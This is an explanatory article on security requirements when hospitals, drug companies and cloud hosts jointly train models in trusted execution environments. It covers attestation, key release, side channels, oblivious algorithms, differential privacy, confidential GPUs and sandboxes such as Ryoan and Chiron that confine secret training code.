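# Multi-party security requirements in joint machine learning with trusted execution environments

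## The parties, what each wants protected, and how a trusted execution environment works

In joint machine learning, several organisations train or use a model together, each contributing data, a model, software or computers that the others lack. They often do not trust one another with these contributions. One way to work together despite this is to use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose contents the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read or alter. The industry calls the use of TEEs confidential computing.

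For example, a hospital might have the records of patients who took a certain medicine, and a drug company might have a secret model that predicts the medicine's side effects. The company wants to improve the model by training it on those records, using code that is also secret. The hospital would then use the improved model on new patients. Both rent computers from a cloud provider. Here the hospital is the data owner, the drug company is the model owner and the cloud provider is the host. Somebody also has to build and run the joint service, and this service operator may be the drug company or a fourth firm. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) also counts the receiver of the result as a separate party.

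| Asset | Who needs it secret | Secret from whom | What has to be proved, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | Hospital | Drug company, host | To the hospital: only the agreed code reads the records, and it passes them to nobody |
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Drug company | Hospital, host | To the drug company: the weights are readable only inside genuine protected hardware that runs the agreed program |
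| Training code | Drug company | Hospital, host | To the drug company: the host runs the code unaltered and cannot copy it |
| Result: predictions for new patients | Hospital | Drug company, host | To the hospital: the agreed model produced them from the hospital's own inputs |
| Result: improved weights | Drug company | Hospital, host | To the drug company: the agreed training really took place. To the hospital: the weights reveal almost nothing about any one patient |

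The middle columns of the table are about confidentiality, which means that no unauthorised party learns the data, the model or the code. Most of the last column is about integrity, which means that the agreed code ran on the agreed inputs and nobody altered the result. The host contributes no secret of its own and mainly wants assurance that a customer's program cannot crash its machines.

Duy, Noh and colleagues (2021), in *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments*, give a data owner two requirements. The program must respect the privacy of the data while it runs, and the finished model must hold no traces that lead back to a person. The hospital's demand about the improved weights is the second requirement. Hardware can help with the first but not the second, because a model can memorise records and repeat them later. The usual remedy is differential privacy,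 a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change what is released. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outcomes, Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. With a small ε, someone who studies the weights can hardly tell whether a given patient was in the data. Training procedures achieve this by adding random noise, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

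The hardest problem in the table is the conflict between protecting the records and protecting the training code. The hospital wants to inspect any code that touches its records, since that code could copy them into the weights or send them straight to the drug company. The drug company wants to keep the same code hidden. Duy and colleagues describe these requirements as conflicting, and an ordinary TEE does not resolve the conflict. It can prove which program is running, but that proof is of little use to a hospital that has never seen the program. A milder conflict arises when people use a finished model. *SpliTEE* (2026), a design for private queries to a language model, names two "competing privacy goals": the user should not learn the weights, and the provider should not learn the prompt. It excludes attacks in which a user asks so many questions that the answers reveal the model. This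 exclusion is common and reasonable, since isolation hides the weights but not the answers.

No TEE can keep the service running, either, because the host can always switch the machine off. *Confidential Computing* (Bertani et al.) compares the threat models of four commercial technologies, from Intel, AMD, Arm and IBM, and all four exclude denial of service against the customer's protected machine. The hospital and the drug company therefore still depend on the host for availability, and have to rely on contracts or a second provider.

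### Four arrangements of the parties

Duy and colleagues reviewed more than 140 works and sorted the multi-party designs among them into four scenarios by who owns what and who might attack whom.

In collaborative training, several data owners, such as five hospitals, train a model that they will all share. Each wants its records hidden from the other owners and from the host. Inspecting the code causes no conflict, because they all want the same protection and none of them needs the code kept secret. They can read the training program together beforehand and then check that it is the one that runs.

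It does arise in machine learning as a service, where one company owns the model and the program and its customers supply the data. The hospital and the drug company are an example of this arrangement. Each side regards the other as a possible attacker, and both distrust the host.

On-device models run on the user's phone or in their car, so the user is both data owner and host. This makes the data easier to protect and the model much harder to protect. Duy and colleagues cite a large study of mobile apps by Sun and colleagues, which found that 41% of the apps with a built-in model did not protect it, and 66% of those that tried did so inadequately.

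The last scenario is federated learning. A central server sends every participant a copy of the model, each participant trains it on local data and returns only the updated weights, and the server merges the updates into one model and repeats the process. The raw data never leave the participants, but the updates can still reveal information about the data. Mo and colleagues list attacks that reconstruct the original inputs, infer a private attribute, or establish that a particular record was in the training set. Participants therefore want the updates hidden. The server needs protection from participants who may send corrupted updates and ruin the shared model. Duy and colleagues list the model and the program as confidential to the server, but add that designers often do not treat the model as confidential here because every participant has to train it.

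The classification is still useful, but the survey's account of the hardware is out of date. In 2021 Duy and colleagues wrote that no commercial-grade accelerator (a chip such as a GPU, which does the heavy arithmetic of machine learning) could take part in a TEE. The designs they reviewed mostly assumed computation on the main processor alone, which ruled out large models. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, can now take part in a TEE through its confidential mode. The mode became generally available in June 2024, according to Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, and NVIDIA has since extended it to newer chips.

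### From isolation to key release

On an ordinary computer, the operating system can read the memory of every program it runs. In a cloud, the hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into many virtual ones, can also read the memory of all of them. With a TEE, the processor reserves part of the memory for the protected program and blocks access by everything else, including the operating system and the hypervisor.

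Memory chips sit outside the processor, so isolation also requires encryption. An encryption engine next to the memory controller encrypts data on the way out to memory and decrypts it on the way back, using a key that never leaves the hardware. Inside the processor, the program works on unencrypted data, which is the main reason TEEs are fast. *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) points out that the computation itself runs at the processor's normal speed and that the overhead comes from handling encrypted inputs.

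The untrusted host loads the software into the protected area, and the hospital still has no way to tell what is inside. So at launch the TEE computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the software that the host has copied in. If the host changes a single byte, the hash changes.

Remote attestation carries the measurement to the hospital. The hardware produces a report that contains the measurement, the processor model and the firmware version, and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. On Intel's TDX, for instance, the protected machine passes its report to a separate enclave on the same host, which signs it with a key that Intel has certified. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the standard terms. The attester is the machine being checked. The verifier checks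 the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value. The relying party, here the hospital, acts on the result. The report can also include a key for an encrypted connection, so that the hospital knows the connection ends inside the TEE and not at the host.

The last step is key release. The hospital encrypts its records before uploading them and releases the decryption key only after attestation succeeds. The drug company does the same with its weights. Neither has to trust the other's check, because each sets the conditions for releasing its own key. Birkholz and colleagues describe almost the same use case, in which a manufacturer's service releases a model, or the key to an encrypted copy already on the device, once the device has passed attestation.

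Many customers leave the keys with a key service that the cloud provider runs. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, observes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that this means customers must trust the provider again. A key service run by someone else avoids the problem but adds another system whose failure stops everything.

#### What attestation leaves open

A TEE does not necessarily keep code secret. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines a TEE by three properties: data confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity. It lists code confidentiality only as something a particular TEE may also provide. This is because, as ANSSI explains, the processor needs an unencrypted program to start from, and the host can read that program before it launches. To keep code secret, the parties can launch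 a small public program, attest it, and let it fetch the secret code in encrypted form. This protects the drug company's code from the host, but the hospital still cannot tell from the measurement what the hidden code will do with the records, because the measurement covers only the small loader. Some designs add a sandbox, a restricted area that stops a program from sending out or storing what it reads.

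Even for public code, the measurement can be incomplete, because software can load more code after launch that the original hash does not cover. The standard solution is a chain in which the firmware checks the operating system before starting it, and the operating system does the same for the application. In October 2025, ANSSI judged that customers could not verify the whole chain for protected virtual machines on any current cloud offering, partly because providers supply the first stage themselves and often do not publish it. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a more mundane gap, in which an administrator of Kubernetes, the common software for managing cloud workloads, can open a command line inside a protected virtual machine and inspect its contents. The EnclaveX design measures the application separately, releases keys only to the application, and disables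 the functions that would let the administrator dump its memory.

Side channels are a different kind of leak, in which timing, memory access patterns or similar traces reveal information even though the contents stay encrypted. Li and colleagues give the example of a binary search, in which the sequence of memory locations the program visits reveals the item it was looking for. Duy and colleagues describe an attack that worked out a protected model's answer from its memory accesses alone. Programmers can write code whose access pattern is the same for every input, though this makes it slower.

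### Enclaves, confidential virtual machines and confidential GPUs

TEEs differ in how much software they enclose. An enclave protects part of one program. Intel's SGX is the best-known example, and most of the cloud research that Duy and colleagues reviewed used it. An enclave has a small trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold, so there is less code to review. However, developers have to split their program into trusted and untrusted parts, and machine-learning frameworks are large and hard to split. Developers worked around this with compatibility layers that run whole applications inside an enclave, but ANSSI remarks that this loses the benefit of the small trusted computing base. Early SGX also offered only 96 megabytes of usable protected memory, while a language model with eight billion parameters needs several gigabytes.

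A confidential virtual machine protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP work this way. Existing software runs without changes, and cloud providers can fit such machines into their current systems. But the parties have to trust an entire operating system, and a flaw anywhere in it may expose the records.

In current practice, a confidential GPU joins the main processor's TEE rather than forming one on its own, and the two encrypt everything that passes between them. The GPU also needs its own attestation, which Schambach and colleagues describe for NVIDIA's H100 generation. Software inside the confidential virtual machine sends the GPU a random number, so that an old report cannot be reused. The GPU returns a report containing that number and its measurements, signed with a key that it derives at start-up. A permanent identity key in the device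 certifies the signing key. The verifier checks the certificates, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them, downloads the reference values for the driver and firmware in use, and compares them one by one with the measurements in the report.

The extent of GPU protection depends on the generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 encrypts its traffic with the main processor, but not its own memory or the direct links between GPUs. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. It also lets several customers share one set of linked GPUs, which creates a new gap in attestation. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a customer can check the state of each GPU but cannot yet attest the host-run software that configures the links, or the routes it has set up. NVIDIA describes its latest platform, Vera Rubin, as extending confidential computing across a full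 rack of 72 GPUs. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that it would become available in the second half of 2026.

Estimates of how much protection reduces throughput vary widely. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same workloads with protection on and off on a server with eight B200 GPUs. Throughput for answering queries fell by about 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with unmodified software. Throughput for training on all eight GPUs fell by 10–13%, because training sends a lot of encrypted traffic between the chips. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting small losses. Schambach and colleagues measured much larger losses on an H200, a close relative of the H100. Throughput for a small language model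 fell by 63% when it handled one request at a time and by 35% with batches of 64.

The two studies used different chips, models and software, so their figures are not directly comparable, but Asad and Grunseid's measurements suggest one reason they differ. Protection adds about 12 microseconds each time the main processor sends the GPU a command to start work. Their test program issued 181 such commands for each step of text generation and ran 2.4 times slower with protection on. When they recorded all the commands once and sent them as a single bundle, the slowdown shrank to 4%. The arithmetic inside the GPU takes almost no extra time. The slowdown should therefore be small for a service with large batches and tuned software, and will probably be large for one that answers single requests on standard software.

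### The cryptographic alternatives

Cryptography offers two ways to compute on secret data without a TEE. Homomorphic encryption lets the host calculate on encrypted data and return an encrypted answer, so the host never sees the records and nobody has to trust its chips. Secure multi-party computation splits the inputs among several parties, who follow a protocol that gives them the result but not one another's inputs. Both methods are slow. Allen and colleagues contrast a TEE overhead of under 7% for running a language model with roughly five minutes per token (a word or part of a word) for PUMA, a multi-party system from 2023 running a model with seven billion parameters. Homomorphic encryption is improving quickly. *Cachemir* (2026) applies it to models as large as Llama-3-8B, and *TurboFHE* (2026) spreads the work over several GPUs. However, the Confidential Computing Consortium points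 out that homomorphic encryption does not by itself prove that the host performed the right operations. Li and colleagues also note that many of the cryptographic protocols assume every party follows the rules, and that protecting against parties who cheat adds a large further overhead. Many designers choose a TEE because it runs ordinary programs at tolerable speed and covers both confidentiality and integrity.

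In the literature on TEEs, "multi-party" machine learning means only that several parties that don't trust each other take part. It does not refer to secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique that Duy and colleagues explicitly exclude from their use of the term.

Designers who choose a trusted execution environment give up a guarantee that rests on mathematics. The parties have to trust the manufacturer, because every attestation report depends on its keys, and hope that nobody finds a usable side channel. They still need some confidence in the host, because the chip vendors' security promises exclude physical attacks. ANSSI recommends confidential virtual machines as an extra layer of defence for most cloud users, but advises against relying on them when the host itself may be hostile. In that case, ANSSI says the customer should find a provider it trusts or use its own hardware.

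## Data owners train a shared model with code they have all approved

Collaborative training is the simplest of the four arrangements, because the data owners all want the same thing. Suppose five hospitals each have too few patients with a rare disease to train a good diagnostic model. Together they have enough, but none may show its records to the others or to the cloud provider. *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors* (Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) described the first TEE design for this situation, built on Intel's SGX enclaves.

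The hospitals first agree on the training code. Anyone can write it, as long as all five can read it and work out the measurement that the compiled program should have. Each hospital then encrypts its records with its own key and uploads them.

The host then starts an enclave with the agreed code, and each hospital attests it before releasing its key. Once the enclave has all five keys, it decrypts the records, trains on the pooled data and encrypts the finished model so that every hospital can open it.

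### What a contributor can and cannot check

Each hospital can tell from the report that genuine Intel hardware is running the program it approved. It also knows from reading the code that the program outputs only the model and gives everyone the same one. It does not need to rely on the other four hospitals for any of this.

One careless or malicious hospital can spoil the model with false data, which is known as poisoning, and nobody else is allowed to inspect its records. The agreed code could reject impossible values, such as a patient aged 300, but plausible false records would get through. Later designs do not solve this problem either. *Efficient Deep Learning on Multi-Source Private Data* (Hynes, Cheng and Song, 2018), for example, assumes that every contributor supplies honest data.

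It can also be hard for the hospitals to confirm that the measurement in the report matches the code they read. A measurement identifies the compiled program, so a hospital has to compile the source code itself and get exactly the same bytes. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) tried this in *They don't care about this* for 115 TEE deployments from a public list of SGX software and two cloud marketplaces. For 88 of them, the developers had not provided the source code, a reference to compare the result with, or either one. Only ten of the other 27 produced the right measurement, and three of those needed unpublished information from the developers. In total, 105 of the 115 deployments (91%) could not be reproduced.

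The technical causes of irreproducible builds are often trivial. Some compilers, for example, write the build time into the program, which changes its hash. But ten of the 12 developers Wilde and colleagues interviewed gave reproducibility no priority or had not considered it. Five hospitals that commission their own code can avoid the problem by specifying the compiler version and build settings from the start. If they buy a finished product, they will probably have to trust the vendor about what is in it.

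### Why encrypted memory still leaks

Most of the 2016 paper is about side channels, especially how the host can find out which memory addresses the enclave uses. With SGX, the host's operating system manages the enclave's memory in four-kilobyte blocks, and it can make a block inaccessible and wait for the program to try to access it.

An attacker can track the enclave's memory use more precisely through the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor. *MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual attack, in which the attacker fills the cache with its own data, lets the enclave run, and then checks which of those entries have disappeared. Each missing entry reveals an address the enclave used, typically to within 64 bytes. The hospitals would not notice, since the machine belongs to somebody else. *How Would Oblivious Memory Boost Graph Analytics on Trusted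 Processors?* (2025) points out that they also cannot detect attacks through devices attached to the machine.

Suppose the enclave holds a table with eight entries, one for each stage of a disease, and each entry fills its own 64-byte block. When the program processes a patient at stage 5, it fetches the fifth entry. Whoever controls the host sees the access to the fifth block and learns the patient's stage without decrypting anything.

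An oblivious lookup reads all eight entries, in the same order, for every patient. For each entry i, the program computes a mask mᵢ, which consists entirely of ones if i is the stage it wants and entirely of zeros otherwise. It then calculates

result = (entry₁ AND m₁) OR (entry₂ AND m₂) OR … OR (entry₈ AND m₈).

Seven of the terms are zero, so the result is the fifth entry. The program makes the comparison in the processor's registers, which the host cannot see, and contains no "if" that would make its path depend on the patient. The host sees the same eight reads whatever the stage. An algorithm is data-oblivious when the full sequence of memory addresses it accesses depends only on public facts, such as the number of records.

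Obliviousness requires eight reads here instead of one. A table with a million entries would require a million, so the overhead depends heavily on how an algorithm uses memory.

### Five algorithms and their overheads

Ohrimenko and colleagues wrote oblivious versions of five common algorithms. The last two columns of the table give their running times as multiples of the time an ordinary program takes on unencrypted data without SGX.

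| Algorithm | What ordinary code reveals | Oblivious version | SGX and encryption only | With obliviousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Results of a few steps, such as picking the largest of several values | Replaces those steps with masked ones | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine (finds a boundary between two classes) | Which records lie close to the boundary or on the wrong side | Computes an update for every record and masks out the unneeded ones | 1.07 | 1.08 |
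| K-means (sorts records into k groups) | Which group each record joins | Touches all k groups for every record | 1.91 | 2.99 |
| Decision trees (prediction with finished trees) | The path each record takes through the tree | Finds each node by an oblivious lookup | 1.22 | 31.1 |
| Matrix factorisation (predicts ratings from past ratings) | Who rated what | Rearranges the data with sorting steps whose order is fixed | 1.07 | 115 |

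Neural networks have the lowest overhead because they were already almost oblivious. They spend nearly all their time multiplying large matrices, which takes the same operations in the same order whatever the numbers are. Decision trees and matrix factorisation are fast on an ordinary computer because they skip most of the data. A tree with thousands of nodes needs only a dozen or so for one prediction, and a typical customer has rated very few of the available films. The oblivious versions have to hide which data they skip, so they lose most of the time saved. Even so, Ohrimenko and colleagues report that their overheads are several orders of magnitude lower than those of earlier systems based on secure multi-party computation.

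This good result does not hold for all neural networks. Some recommendation systems have an output layer with hundreds of thousands of neurons, one for each possible label, and developers speed up training by activating only a few of them for each input. The choice of neurons depends on the input, so the pattern of memory accesses again leaks information about it. *TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) hides this choice inside an Intel TDX virtual machine. On the largest dataset, with 325,000 output neurons, it took 26 minutes to process one batch of 32 inputs. A system that used oblivious RAM, a general technique that disguises every memory access with extra reads and reshuffling, took 208 hours.

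That is a 470-fold speed-up, but it is still much too slow. The team extrapolates that a single pass over that dataset would take 24,364 hours, nearly three years, on 44 processor threads. A pass over the smallest dataset would take about 30 hours. The protection is also narrower than in some other designs, because Qu and colleagues exclude timing attacks and do not claim that the compiled program is oblivious throughout.

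Programs still need software defences against side-channel attacks on newer hardware. *Obelix* (Wichelmann, Rabich and colleagues, 2025) reports that chip makers are slowly adding defences against some of these attacks and will leave others unaddressed. The paper's tool is meant for developers who know little about side channels, and it hardens programs automatically by keeping both code and data in oblivious RAM.

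### What the finished model reveals

Oblivious code protects the records during training, but every hospital holds the model afterwards, and the 2016 design does not limit what a hospital can learn from it about the other hospitals' patients. Allen and colleagues cite theoretical results suggesting that a model encodes most explicitly the records closest to its decision boundaries, which here would be the borderline cases. They list as an open research question what kind of attestation could meaningfully assure people of their privacy when their records are used in training.

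Hynes and colleagues addressed the problem with Myelin, a system that combines oblivious training in an SGX enclave with differential privacy. The enclave limits how strongly any one record can influence each training step and adds random noise before updating the model. Because the noise is part of the attested program, every data owner can check that nobody has left it out. Unlike the hospitals, the data owners here only supply records, and a single customer receives the model.

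Myelin also closes some smaller leaks. It requests a fixed-size chunk from every data owner at each step, so that network traffic reveals nothing about the contents. It adds a tiny random number to the data because processors take measurably longer to handle values extremely close to zero, and the delay could reveal their presence.

Hynes and colleagues tested the system on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. It lengthened one pass over the training images from 6.12 to 6.68 minutes for a network called VGG9, and from 12.3 to 12.9 minutes for the deeper ResNet-32. The loss of accuracy was more serious, from 89.5% to 84.4% for VGG9 and from 92.4% to 90.8% for ResNet-32. The formal privacy guarantee was also fairly weak. Under the definition given earlier, its ε of 4 means that one person's record could make a particular outcome up to e⁴, or about 55, times as likely. Attackers often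 achieve much less than the formal limit allows, but a hospital that wanted a stricter limit would have to accept more noise.

Even a strict differential privacy limit can fail if the TEE leaks in some other way, such as through running time, which the limit does not cover. Kirschte and colleagues demonstrated this with decision trees trained at ε = 0.1. An attacker who saw only how long training took had to tell whether the data included one particular record. The attacker detected the record 29% of the time when it was present, with false alarms in only 0.2% of cases. At that false alarm rate, ε = 0.1 would allow a detection rate of about 0.22% from the model alone. The datasets had only about three records each and the models had 30,000 trees, which makes the effect of one record on training time unusually easy to measure.

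The host can also remove the noise by restoring an older saved state, making the TEE repeat the same training with fresh noise, and averaging the results. An earlier defence withheld the repeated results but let the computation run, so the host could still collect as many timings as it wanted. The MammothDP system records each job before the computation begins. After a crash, it allows only a rerun of the same job with the same random numbers.

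Its training code also takes the same steps for every dataset of a given size, and data owners add a random number of dummy records to disguise that size. This code ran between 1.6 and 69.4 times slower than the ordinary version. Kirschte and colleagues designed the system with the European Health Data Space in mind. This EU scheme for sharing health data requires both a secure processing environment and anonymised results. The slowdown may well be acceptable for a few large studies a year.

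### Training on an accelerator

Two members of the 2016 team, Kapil Vaswani and Cédric Fournet, later helped move multi-party training from the main processor to an accelerator. In *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2023) describe ITX, a set of security extensions they built into a Graphcore chip.

All parties review the training script, compile it on their own machines, and confirm that they get the same programs and manifest, a file that describes the job and lists who will receive the model. They upload their encrypted files and request an attestation report from the chip. The report covers the manifest and identifies every participant, so each hospital can see who else is taking part before it releases its key. The hospitals can then go offline. The chip decrypts code and data only within itself and encrypts the finished model for the receivers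 in the manifest. Unlike NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, it doesn't need a TEE on the main processor.

The chip's design also removes much of the access-pattern problem. The chip keeps its working data in its own memory, where every access takes the same time, and it has no cache for an attacker to watch. The compiler fixes the order of all operations in advance, and one job occupies the entire chip. According to Vaswani and colleagues, the host can therefore time a whole batch but not the individual layers of the model.

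Training the largest of three image-recognition networks took 1,123 seconds with protection and 1,089 without, an overhead of 3%. The overhead for the smallest was 58%, but almost all of it came from starting and ending the protected session, and that time becomes negligible when training runs for days. The protected chip trained 13 to 17 times faster than an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine with 48 processor cores.

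The ITX prototype lacked some features that matter to the hospitals. Its software used only one chip at a time, and the links between chips were not encrypted. It also did not yet compare the decrypted program with the hash in the manifest, which is how the hospitals would confirm that the running code is the code everyone approved.

The 3% figure therefore excludes the overhead of protecting traffic between chips, which caused all of the training slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured on Blackwell GPUs. Their models had more than 40 billion parameters, so collaborative training is now practical at a scale that was not feasible in 2016.

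Organisations with older GPUs have a more limited option. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a TEE on the main processor generates the noise for differential privacy and updates the model, while an unprotected GPU does the heavy arithmetic. The TEE recalculates a random sample of the GPU's work to detect falsified results. This can prove to an auditor that the training respected differential privacy, but the GPU has to work on unencrypted data, so the data owners would probably need a host they already trust.

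All the multi-party designs here also require that every data owner can inspect the training code. This works for five hospitals using a standard training script, but not for a company that keeps its script secret.

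## A service provider runs secret training code on a customer's secret data

A hospital that wants a diagnostic model but has nobody who can build one can hire a company that trains models as a service on the company's own computers. The company is the model owner, the service operator and the host, and its business depends on keeping its training code secret. Google's Prediction API was a service of this kind, and *Chiron* (Hunt, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes it as hiding every detail of how it designed and trained a customer's model.

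The hospital isn't allowed to read this code, so attestation alone gives it little protection. If one line of the program sends every patient's record to the company, attestation still succeeds because the expected measurement includes that line. An enclave keeps outsiders from reading the program's memory, but it doesn't stop the program from sending out what it has read.

### A public sandbox around secret code

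*Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu et al., 2016) proposes a way to satisfy both sides. The enclave first loads a sandbox whose code is public, and the hospital inspects and attests this sandbox. The sandbox then loads the company's secret program and controls everything the program can send out. The hospital still doesn't know what the program does, but this matters much less if the program cannot pass the records on.

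One sandbox can serve many companies, so their customers can share the work of reviewing it and reproducing its measurement. Both the companies and their customers have to trust the sandbox, and the Chiron paper assumes that a disinterested third party will distribute it.

The sandbox and the secret program share one enclave. The operating system would normally keep them apart, but here it belongs to the company, so Ryoan uses software fault isolation, which confines a program by restricting the machine code it may contain. The company compiles its program into the format of Native Client, a sandbox developed by Google. Before the program starts, a verifier inside the enclave disassembles it and checks the instructions. The verifier rejects any program that could access memory outside its assigned range, jump to an unapproved address or call the operating system directly. These checks don't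 require any knowledge of the program's purpose. Ryoan also prevents the program from generating new code while it runs, since the verifier would not have checked that code.

Even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can carry information. A malicious program could request five files when a patient has stage 5 of a disease, and the company could learn the stage by counting the requests. So once the program has received a customer's data, Ryoan handles its requests inside the enclave. It keeps temporary files in protected memory and gives the program a fixed pool of memory. It also pads or cuts the output to a length that depends only on the length of the input. The drawback is that the program and all its data must fit into the enclave's memory, because the host would see anything being fetched from disk.

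#### Why a request must leave nothing behind

If the program could remember one patient's record after answering the request, the company could pose as a customer, send its own request and receive the record as the answer. Keeping data between requests also makes slow leaks worse. Hunt and colleagues give the example of an email filter that finds a password in one message and reveals it bit by bit through how long it takes to process later messages.

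Ryoan therefore lets the program process each input once and then wipes everything it has changed. Restarting the program each time would be too slow. For example, the virus scanner in the Ryoan tests takes 24 seconds to load its database and about an eighth of a second to check an email. Instead, Ryoan saves a copy of the program's memory after start-up, before any customer data arrive, and restores the changed parts after each request, which takes less than 10 milliseconds. The host also can't feed the program the same input repeatedly, because Ryoan sets up all its encrypted connections again if any of them breaks.

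The design can also link the secret programs of several companies. In one example from the paper, the genetic testing firm 23andMe converts a customer's health data into a list of features and passes them to Amazon's machine-learning service for a prediction. 23andMe wants to hide its conversion method, so Ryoan marks the features with one label for the customer and another for 23andMe. Amazon's program cannot remove either label, and the result must go back through a 23andMe program before the customer receives it.

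Hunt and colleagues compared four applications in Ryoan with the same applications on ordinary Linux.

| Application | Input | Increase in running time |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 12 images | 27% |
| Spam and virus filtering | 250 emails, 30% with attachments | 48% |
| French–English translation | 30 short paragraphs | 91% |
| Disease prediction | 20,000 small health records | 419% |

Disease prediction did so badly because each record needs only about a millisecond of computation, compared with about two seconds for an image, so padding and resetting take up most of the time. The figures are partly estimates, because the design relied on features of a second version of SGX that no available processor had. The team assumed that the new instructions would take a tenth as long as entering and leaving an enclave. If they took just as long, they would add another 25% to the time for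 email filtering.

### One training job from upload to queries

Ryoan lets a program process each input only once, which doesn't work for training because a training program goes through the same records many times. Chiron instead keeps each enclave for one customer's entire job and does not reuse it.

The ban on generating code also conflicts with Theano, the machine-learning framework that Chiron uses, which speeds up training by writing and compiling new code for each model. Chiron therefore places Theano and a C compiler inside the enclave but outside the sandbox. The company's secret code sends them a description of the model, and they produce the program that trains it. The hospital therefore has to trust a large body of software besides the sandbox. Hunt and colleagues assume that Theano is safe because it is public and other people have scrutinised it, which gives the hospital less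 assurance than checking the code itself would.

At the start of a job, the company starts several training enclaves and a parameter server, a separate enclave that combines their updates. The company then loads its secret code into the sandboxes. The code may still use the network at this point, for instance to fetch the latest settings. The hospital attests every training enclave, but it also has to check that they all belong to the same job, because SGX lets the host run many copies of an enclave. The parameter server generates a random number, and each training enclave forwards it to the hospital. If the numbers differ, the hospital sends no data.

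The hospital then divides its records among the enclaves and uploads them encrypted. The sandbox cuts off the secret code's access to the network and the disk before the code can read the records. The code looks at the records, chooses a type of model and the training settings, and feeds the records to Theano in batches. Meanwhile, each enclave exchanges updates with the parameter server on a fixed schedule, so the timing of the messages reveals nothing about the records.

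When training ends, Chiron encrypts the model with a key the hospital supplied. The company stores the encrypted file, and the hospital receives a hash of the model. To get a prediction, the hospital sends an encrypted query and this hash to a query enclave, which checks that the company has not substituted an older model.

| Step | What the hospital sees | What the company sees as host | What the secret code can read |
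|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Attestation of the sandbox and Theano | Its own code | Network and files |
| Upload | Its own records | Encrypted records | The records |
| Training | Nothing | Encrypted updates on a fixed schedule, and the total running time | The records and the unfinished model |
| Storage | A hash of the model | The encrypted model | Nothing, as it has stopped |
| Queries | The predictions | Encrypted queries and answers | Queries and answers, inside a new sandbox, if the company's code has to prepare the inputs |

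The hospital has the key and the company has the file, so neither can read the model alone. The model stays secret from the hospital only as long as the company keeps the file to itself. If the company rented computers from a third party, it would presumably also have to trust that host not to give the hospital a copy.

#### Speed and accuracy

Hunt and colleagues compared Chiron with unmodified Theano on two image-recognition tasks. The first used the 50,000 CIFAR training photographs, and the second used ImageNetLite, a selection of 250,000 larger images in 200 categories. The Chiron results below use the most frequent of the three exchange schedules they tried.

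| Task | Training enclaves | Accuracy, Theano | Accuracy, Chiron | Hours, Theano | Hours, Chiron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR | 2 | 89.56% | 89.17% | 9.70 | 9.92 |
| CIFAR | 4 | 88.89% | 88.38% | 6.09 | 6.59 |
| CIFAR | 8, on one machine | 88.52% | 86.66% | 3.14 | 3.91 |
| ImageNetLite | 16 | 55.12% | 52.41% | 39.83 | 38.85 |

Accuracy falls because an enclave on a fixed schedule often works with outdated weights. It fell to 81.09% with eight enclaves and the least frequent schedule. The last row conflicts with the paper's text, which reports that Chiron slowed ImageNetLite training by 16%, while the paper's table shows Chiron finishing slightly sooner. The paper also estimates higher computing costs for Chiron, $43.12 against $36.19, so the slowdown is probably real and the Theano time a mistake. Queries took less than 1% longer with Chiron.

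These times also include estimated SGX overhead, and Chiron cannot use GPUs. The tests show that the design was practical for models with a few million weights, but they provide little evidence about the much larger models that companies train today.

### What the hidden code can still leak

In collaborative training, the data owners have read the code and know that it isn't designed to leak anything. Here the code may be designed to leak data by signaling to the host. Security researchers call such a deliberate leak a covert channel.

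| Possible leak | Ryoan | Chiron |
|---|---|---|
| Network, files and system calls | Blocked | Blocked |
| Length of messages | Blocked | Blocked |
| Running time | Limited to one signal per request | Open, with room for dozens of bits |
| Memory and cache use | Open | Open |
| Data hidden in the finished model | Does not arise, as Ryoan only answers requests | Possible, but only the customer can query the model |

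Training code can hide more of the customer's data in the finished model than anywhere else. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) showed that malicious training code can store much of its training data in a model without noticeably reducing the model's accuracy. In one case, the model leaked 70% of a collection of 10,000 documents. A hospital that tested only the accuracy of such a model would find nothing wrong. Chiron, which Song and Shmatikov also worked on, prevents the company from reading or querying the model, so the company can't retrieve the hidden data. It does not try to stop the code from hiding data in the model.

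That protection ends if the hospital publishes the model or lets other people query it. It also doesn't help the drug company from the first section, which wanted to keep the improved weights for itself. Chiron can train a model for the hospital alone, but it can't safely return one to the company that wrote the code. Doing so would require some trusted part of the system to limit what the weights can reveal, for example by adding noise.

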